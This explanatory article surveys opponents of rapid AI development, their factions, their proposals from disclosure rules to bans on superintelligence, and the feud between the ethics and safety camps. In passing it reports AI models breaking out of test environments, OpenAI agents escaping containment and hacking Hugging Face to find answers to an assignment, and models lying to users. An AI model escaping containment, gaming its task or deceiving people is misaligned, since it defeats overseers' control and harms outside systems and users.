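# Divisions among opponents of rapid AI development

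## Who opposes rapid AI development?

Opposition to rapid AI development is a loose collection of campaigns, many of them in the United States and Britain. Their supporters want companies to build artificial intelligence more slowly, under tighter rules, or in some cases not at all. In early 2023 most of the argument took place among researchers and people in the technology industry. By 2026 farmers, nurses, screenwriters, an evangelical pastor and a former Tea Party leader had joined. Most of them think that a handful of companies are moving too fast and are accountable to too few people. They disagree about what the danger is, what governments should do, which tactics are acceptable and whom to work with.

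Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. Superintelligence is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. (US federal agencies now have instructions to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a much broader use of the term.) Many campaigners speak instead of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control is included because people could survive and still be unable to correct or switch off the systems that run their world.

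### Six groups and their worries

People in the AI safety camp worry mainly about catastrophe or loss of control from advanced AI. Their proposed remedies range from technical research inside the companies to a complete stop. Their campaign groups include PauseAI, which organises protests, and ControlAI, which lobbies politicians. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Ahmed and colleagues in describing the camp as an epistemic community, meaning researchers who share methods, a concern for catastrophic risk, and some of the same funders. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism (a philosophy and network of people devoted to doing the most good that evidence allows). Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, puts its spending on the risks of advanced AI since 2016 at more than $530 million.

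Some in this camp began as enthusiasts. Justen traces the camp's origins to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. Around 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that reaching the Singularity (the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence) as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". He now wants frontier AI development shut down. Since 2023, the camp has also taken up concerns about job loss and the concentration of power, which has made it harder to distinguish from other groups.

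The AI ethics camp is concerned with harm that AI systems and companies do now, such as discrimination, exploitation and concentrated power. It took shape in the mid-2010s and gained momentum from research in 2016 that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. One of its main organisations is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) identifies attention to affected communities as the field's distinctive feature. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as focused on control and ethics researchers as focused on justice.

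Data centre opponents object to a visible part of the AI industry, the buildings that hold the computers on which companies train and run AI. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) lists their recurring complaints: electricity bills, water, noise, land use, tax breaks, and distrust of the billionaires behind the projects. Food and Water Watch, an advocacy group, has pushed for a moratorium, a temporary stop on building, in New York State. Many of the other campaigners are neighbours who had not been involved in politics before. *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a New York Times report from spring 2026 carried by the Miami Herald, describes Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana. They did not know what a data centre was until they learned of one planned 300 yards from their home that would use more than 4 million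 gallons of water a day. Bart Snyder sued to halt the project and funded a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it.

Unions and artists want a say in how employers use AI, and protection for their work and pay. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts (HIIG, *AI resistance*, 2025). In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted by 99% to refuse digital scanning on set, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a running log by academics who sympathise with the protests. The log also records that 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026 and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time.

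Conservative populists distrust Silicon Valley and fear that AI will harm jobs, children, and family and religious life. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, is their best-known voice. The former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer chairs their campaign group, Humans First. The Miami Herald reports that the group came out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the safety camp that has had ties to effective altruism.

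Left critics of corporate power focus on the companies' wealth and political connections. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is the most prominent politician among them. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* links the construction boom to the fossil fuel and military industries, and argues that the investment relies on projected demand far beyond any demonstrated need. The QuitGPT campaign asks people to boycott ChatGPT over donations to Trump. This group is hard to separate from the ethics camp, and AI Now belongs to both. Justen thinks the two have largely merged into a left-leaning coalition that he calls "Bluesky AI", after the social network where many of its members post.

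### From an open letter to a resignation

Opposition to rapid AI development first drew wide public attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

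The pause requested in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter was narrower than it sounded. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, exclude other AI research and any system already on the market. Other opponents of rapid AI development still criticized the letter, for different reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that a six-month pause was not enough, while people in the AI ethics camp questioned the attention given to speculative dangers. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign, and no pause followed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of disputes over AI, nonetheless credits the letter with stirring debate on regulation and safety audits.

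Two months later, in May 2023, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The letter had given a minimum length for the pause, whereas PauseAI's *About Us* says development should stop until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. By May 2024 PauseAI was coordinating protests in thirteen countries. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a legally separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist.

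Other groups formed alongside PauseAI, partly because of disagreements over method. ControlAI, also founded in 2023, avoided demonstrations and lobbied legislators, though it hired a blimp to fly over that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Stop AI followed in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that, according to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them break the law.

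In 2025 protest spread well beyond these circles. In June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking safety commitments. In August residents of San Marcos, Texas, marched to City Hall against planned data centres in a "March for Water and a Sustainable Future" (photograph in Lissner, 2026, *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*). In September three people, including Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. The same year more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter demanding that management not power AI with dirty energy, develop it without employee voices, or allow its use for violence, surveillance or deportation. Even so, Waging Nonviolence (2025) was still urging readers that June to build a movement that would connect the Hollywood strike and wrongful arrests caused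 by biased algorithms with insiders' warnings of extinction.

Growth was faster in 2026. The Contentious Politics of AI Network called a February march in London the biggest anti-AI protest ever. PauseAI US grew from five active local groups in 2025 to 30 by spring 2026. Teirstein and Yoder counted more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing about 1,500 planned data centres, and reported that at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, had stalled or been blocked in the first three months of the year. In June, Kremer announced a nationwide day of protest for 18 July against data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them" (quoted in Axios, *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026).

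On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous quantities of text. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything", denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt, and said he was leaving the industry.

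Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is not enough to withstand competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop. He argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

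Departing staff had issued warnings before, but this one reached a much larger audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times the figure for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. One person can account for several views, so the audience was probably smaller. The timing also helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

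### Why "movement" is a loose word

The opposition to AI has no formal membership, central leader or shared programme. The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026) concedes in its first lines that the movement "is not one big organized thing", and Teirstein and Yoder describe the data centre campaigns alone as "a series of distinct fights". In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump took nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre data centre project over its tax breaks and its effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, have permanently banned data centres to protect air, water and health. A person could take part in either campaign without having an opinion on superintelligence, although Teirstein and Yoder found that existential fears do bring some people to local meetings.

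Links between opponents, where they exist, tend to be informal. A resident of Chesterton, Indiana, who had defeated a data center project gave her "No Data Center" campaign materials to a coalition in Peculiar, Missouri. Some groups are also connected through donors with ties to effective altruism, who have supported both PauseAI US and a nonprofit whose leader spoke at an evangelical church in Austin. Groups with similar fears do not necessarily cooperate. PauseAI US does not work with Stop AI, and Stop AI has publicly criticised Yudkowsky. Émile Torres, who has been a prominent supporter of Stop AI, is a severe critic of the safety camp and of effective altruism.

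The label "anti-AI" is disputed. When Transformer published its guide in November 2025, commenters speaking for PauseAI objected that they were an AI safety and regulation group, and one offered "anti-AGI" as the accurate term. Transformer added a clarification that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. PauseAI's members say they are mostly techno-optimists, and Justen observes that the typical safety advocate "loves a good Waymo ride", referring to the driverless taxi service. He finds far more hostility to AI products on the left, among people who think less about extinction.

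Others object to different labels. Many critics in the Miami Herald's report say they are far from being Luddites, the nineteenth-century machine-breakers. Michael Grayston, the Austin pastor, asks for "common-sense regulation", and Sandy Bahr of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, said she had not heard the term "doomers" before. The Contentious Politics of AI Network, by contrast, uses "anti-AI" freely and with approval.

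### Published maps of the factions

People began classifying these factions the same week the pause letter appeared. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) treated the dispute as a division within the technology industry, which was reasonable then but would be badly incomplete now. Two later guides, both from the end of 2025, show how much the classification depends on the writer's viewpoint.

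Transformer sorts organisations mainly by tactics, from Stop AI's blockades through PauseAI's lawful protests to ControlAI's lobbying. It also mentions Evitable, a newer group that the AI researcher David Krueger founded to organise the public. It is the better guide to who protests outside an AI company, but it gives data centre opponents only one short paragraph and omits unions, artists and conservative populists. Justen sorts people by worldview. His map includes the ethics camp, Trump's populist base and the accelerationists who want AI to go faster, so it explains alliances in Washington that Transformer's guide cannot. But it does not show unions or the residents fighting data centres as groups, and its safety camp consists of forums, funders and companies and omits PauseAI. Both guides disclose financial ties to Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work. Those ties do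 not make the guides wrong, but they may help explain why both cover the safety camp best.

Researchers closer to the ethics camp have drawn almost the opposite picture. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) presents the AI Resist List, a database whose backers include DAIR. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the rich countries, and labour is the most consistent theme. For example, the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi has nearly 900 members who prepare training data for AI systems. Molnar does not mention the pause groups. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, also leaves them out of its summary of a survey that covers six areas of resistance, from the creative industries to border control. The summary lists "safety risks" among the five reasons people resist AI, but its example is a flawed medical diagnosis.

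## What do the groups want done?

People who march together against AI companies often want different laws. The mildest proposals would require companies to disclose or test what they build but let development continue. Stronger proposals call for a pause or a ban. A pause would halt the building of stronger frontier models until stated conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end, or one that only a later decision can lift. Campaigners and journalists often fail to distinguish between the two.

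The table lists the groups' demands roughly from mildest to strongest. It includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that began moving from technical research into policy in 2023. Pull the Plug, a British campaign, comes last because its demand has no fixed place in that order.

| Demand | What stops | Who must obey | What would end it | Enforcement |
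|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing; companies publish plans and report incidents | The largest developers | Repeal | Fines |
| Outside testing | Release of untested models | Developers of the most advanced models | For each model, a completed test | Fines |
| Licensing | Unlicensed work on advanced AI | Every company that builds or sells it | For each company, a licence | A regulator, with criminal penalties |
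| Pause by treaty (PauseAI, MIRI) | Training of the most powerful general models | Ideally, all countries | Evidence that people can build them safely | Chip tracking, inspections and sanctions in MIRI's draft |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (ControlAI) | Superintelligence, anywhere | All countries and companies | No stated condition | Mutual monitoring, trade penalties |
| Permanent ban on AGI (Stop AI) | AGI, including safe versions | All developers | Nothing | Legal prohibition |
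| Refusal of generative AI | Use of the products | People who choose to refuse | A change of mind | Conscience, boycotts, workplace agreements |
| Binding citizens' assemblies (Pull the Plug) | Whatever the assembly decides | The government, then companies | Whatever the assembly decides | A duty on government to act |

### Rules that let development continue

Disclosure rules burden companies the least. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to delay releasing models. Still, campaigners can hold companies to published commitments. When PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, 60 British politicians signed its open letter.

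Testing rules require a model to be tested before it is sold. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced such a bill in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to the bill text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also draw up options for government control, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

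Under licensing, a company needs permission before it builds or sells an advanced system. Licensing depends on a regulator who can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, and MIRI's researchers think nobody can do that yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what people want.

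### A pause by treaty

PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until the group's conditions on safety and democratic control are met. Until September 2025, its public statement called this a "temporary" pause. PauseAI then deleted the word because some readers took it as a prediction that safety would come soon, and it offered the roughly 700 people who had already signed the statement a chance to withdraw. The group said its position had not changed, which is fair, since the end date had always depended on the safety condition. But if that condition takes fifty years to meet, the pause would be the same as a ban for most people working in AI today.

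PauseAI's statement is a single sentence and leaves the details to negotiators. Scher and colleagues supply some in a draft agreement written for MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

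Enforcement would start with the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised processors, which governments could trace through supply chains, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project.

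The draft also restricts research, though it concedes that doing so is "normally a bad idea". The reason is that better algorithms have been cutting the number of operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, the number falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. The upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one, so a model as capable as one trained at today's upper limit could then be trained with too few operations to need approval.

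Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They suggest ending it once alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree that their methods work, and controls on misuse are in place. World leaders could add other conditions, such as ones on unemployment. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet has the will to sign, and propose starting with transparency measures.

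They also respond to the objection that a system for tracking chips and interviewing researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is close, because otherwise the surveillance would begin long before the protection.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

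ControlAI wants a narrower measure, a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue for it on ControlAI's behalf. They think a country would be right to adopt the ban alone, because a system that nobody can control also threatens its builders.

Leahy and Alfour take a different approach to "precursors", the chips, techniques and present-day models that could lead to superintelligence but also have scientific, commercial and military uses. A country that gave these up alone would be disarming itself, so the two want limits on precursors to take effect only after enough countries have joined. They oppose a US ban on new data centres for the same reason. They also think it would fail, since companies could move abroad or use their existing computers more efficiently. For example, training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language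 model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73.

ControlAI's proposed enforcement goes much further than its main demand. It includes possible export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain level and sanctions on countries that "automate too much of their economy". ControlAI adds that states have a right to defend themselves against any country pursuing superintelligence. An economy could become highly automated without superintelligence, so a government that agreed with the main demand might still object to the treaty.

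### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that supporters of a pause and supporters of a ban could both sign. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". PauseAI's home page, *Don't Let AI Companies Gamble With Our Future*, gives the number of signatures as more than 110,000.

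The words "not lifted before" make the agreement possible. They forbid anyone to lift the prohibition until both conditions hold, but don't require anyone to lift it then. Someone who wants a pause can sign because the sentence describes how the prohibition could end. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist can also sign, expecting that the conditions will never hold or that the prohibition will stay in place even if they do. The condition about public buy-in widens the appeal further by giving a say to people who would object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, perhaps because it would take their work or because they think it offends human dignity.

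The signers' comments are hard to reconcile. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, discusses what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary".

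Observers also disagree about what the statement calls for. The Center for AI Safety describes it as a moratorium, while Bloomberg calls it a ban in the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The blogger thezvi, who signed it, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it is not a call to pause, because developers could go on building ordinary AI. PauseAI nonetheless displays the statement on its home page.

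The same post recounts an objection from Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. Ball thought any real prohibition would need a global authority with alarming powers. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but he objected to a prohibition "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, because he imagined the drafters had included the condition to win over people like Ball.

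Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners had called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. Tegmark is right that a moral demand can come before the details, but the signers of this statement are divided over the details. The statement does not specify who would enforce it, who would judge whether there is scientific consensus, or at what point a developer must stop.

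### Permanent bans, refusal and citizens' assemblies

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would stay in place whatever safety researchers discovered. AGI is less capable than superintelligence, so the ban would apply earlier than a ban on superintelligence. MIRI's draft would also halt development before anyone built AGI that could automate AI research. Both proposals would therefore stop development at a similar point, and they differ mainly over whether anyone may ever go further. Under a permanent ban, governments would not have to decide when a system is safe, but they would still have to define AGI, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

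Some people refuse to use any generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. This position covers the most, since it rejects even the everyday chatbots and image generators that MIRI would leave in use, but it is also the weakest because it binds only those who choose it, unless they act together as Equity's members did over digital scanning. The QuitGPT boycott is narrower, since a person could join it and switch to another company's chatbot.

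Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide AI policy, with conclusions that bind the government. These assemblies usually bring together residents chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote. They might choose a ban, light rules or something that no campaign has proposed. The demand for binding conclusions is ambitious because governments have usually treated such assemblies as advisory, and even a binding decision by a British assembly would apply only in Britain. The demand is also hard to accept for anyone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, because an assembly might vote to allow it.

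### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, put several of these demands into one bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI, and then license the companies that build it.

The bill's definition of superintelligence appears to have changed before the bill was introduced. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include much of what people call AGI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is still a lower bar than outperforming all humans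 on nearly everything. The bill would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is administrative, so the pause could end while alignment remained unsolved, whereas PauseAI's would last until people knew how to build the systems safely. Sanders chose a different ending for his data centre moratorium with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Only a further act of Congress could lift it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

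After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to file plans before development and get approval before public release. People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to close (the "corporate death penalty"). The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements.

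The widest provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". ControlAI's precursors are resources such as chips, but in the bill the term refers to things a system can do. The fullest account is a hostile one, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from a libertarian magazine. It describes a ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one of six listed traits. They include the capacity to:

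- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason's main objection is that the bill would criminalise AI already in use, which has some of these traits. The best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". A defender could reply that automating research means automating all of it, which would exempt models that only help. That reply does not work for deception. Scher and colleagues, who favour stricter limits than Sanders does, write that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts.

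Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and praised medical breakthroughs, so he evidently does not want to outlaw every chatbot. But the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and a cautious company might withdraw a product rather than test the wording in court. The objection looks sound as a criticism of the drafting, but it does not settle whether Congress should ban a more tightly defined list of abilities.

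Other critics rejected the aim itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical progress and cheaper goods. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. ControlAI's reasoning similarly supports the bill's ban on superintelligence but counts against restricting useful AI in one country alone. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

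In November Casar made a narrower proposal, writing on X, "Ban RSI". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. It would apply "until we have better control on the situation", so it would be closer to a pause than the word "ban" implies.

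Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A definition will be difficult to write because AI already contributes to AI research, and a law would have to specify when that help becomes self-improvement. If Congress sets the threshold too low, it will outlaw ordinary programming tools, but if the threshold is too high, the law may not apply until self-improvement is well under way.

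### One testing law, judged by each group

Congress could pass a simpler law requiring a company to let an outside body test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and barring release if the model failed. The company's own staff would probably start using the model after it was trained, before the testers examined it.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which prefers measured steps, would probably call a law requiring approval before release progress. PauseAI probably would too. It has pressed DeepMind to honour voluntary pledges, and its American volunteers lobbied senators in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. It would have had little reason to do either if it accepted nothing short of a treaty. PauseAI would keep asking for a pause, though, because a company that won approval for one model could start training a stronger one the next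 day. Sanders and Casar would presumably find the law incomplete, since approval before release is only one part of their bill.

MIRI's researchers would call a rule that applies at release inadequate, mainly because it comes too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once the system exists, governments also have to control everyone who can run it, and an AI that automates research could already be helping to build its successor. A 2026 incident supports the researchers' point about timing, because such a rule would not have prevented it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar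 to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes continued private development under light regulation as "extremely unsafe". MIRI does not oppose testing itself. It wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt AI development on demand, and inspectors with a right of access could become part of it. ControlAI would object for different reasons. Leahy and Alfour expect any policy that does not directly target superintelligence to fail, and an American test would not bind a developer in China.

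Stop AI has more reason to see the law as a danger, because it thinks nobody should ever build AGI, and a company could gain permission to do so by passing the test. Some in the ethics camp, and some people who refuse generative AI, could also be suspicious. A model might give no help with bioweapons but still copy artists' styles or replace their work, and its maker could then advertise that it had passed a government test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has included outside testing in his own plan for slowing AI, but that would not reassure these critics, and Pull the Plug's supporters would want to know who had set the pass mark.

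Changing the draft law could change some of these groups' positions. Requiring the test before staff could use the model would resolve part of MIRI's complaint. If testers also examined discrimination and effects on workers, some ethics critics might support the law. Stop AI would still object. If MIRI's researchers are right about the science, no developer of superintelligence could today pass a test strict enough to satisfy MIRI, so a law requiring one would work as a pause.

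## Why do critics of present harms and those who fear extinction distrust each other?

The AI ethics camp and the AI safety camp both think AI companies are careless, and both want governments to restrain them, yet they often treat each other as opponents. The ethics camp argues that warnings of extinction take money and attention from people AI already harms, and make the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. The safety camp answers that these critics dismiss a possible catastrophe without showing that it is unlikely.

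In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about facts. People in the safety camp generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in the ethics camp think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how urgent the problem seems, where people think money should go, and whether the other side looks sincere. Anyone who thinks uncontrollable AI is a fantasy will look for another reason why well-funded people keep warning about it.

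### The case against talk of extinction

The best-known statement of the ethics camp's case is a response to the 2023 pause letter, published three days after it. The letter had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Four of the paper's authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. But they thought the letter warned about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing. Their examples were the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

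According to the diversion argument, research money, news coverage and legislators' time are limited. If officials rank dangers by how many people might die, even a small chance of extinction will outrank any harm to a minority, however certain, and the people already affected could wait indefinitely for help. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro quote prominent people who reason roughly this way. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told Rolling Stone that being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

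The critics also associate the focus on extinction with privilege. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". According to Bristow and colleagues, some in the ethics camp go further and suggest that elites focus on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them.

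The hype argument is that the warnings help the companies, because calling a product a threat to civilisation also presents it as extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Gebru and colleagues add that language that treats a chatbot as a mind encourages people to trust its output uncritically and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

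The four wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output. They agreed with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics dependent on Silicon Valley money to make them either.

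### TESCREAL

The reply to the pause letter blamed longtermism, which it called a dangerous ideology. That year Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined a name for a wider group of beliefs. TESCREAL stands for:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and to new, "posthuman" kinds of mind
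- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- rationalism, here meaning the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that they descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which ranked people by supposed worth and intelligence. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice survive among the people building AGI, and that these people make systems that harm marginalised groups while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They would rather have researchers build systems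 for defined tasks, because people can write safety rules for a system with a known purpose.

*Whose Safety?* uses the theory to explain why people who fear AI might build it. A technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity, so someone who believes in both possibilities has a reason to build it first. Yudkowsky once wanted the Singularity as soon as possible and later wanted frontier AI shut down, which shows that people can hold the two attitudes at different times. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres has argued that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

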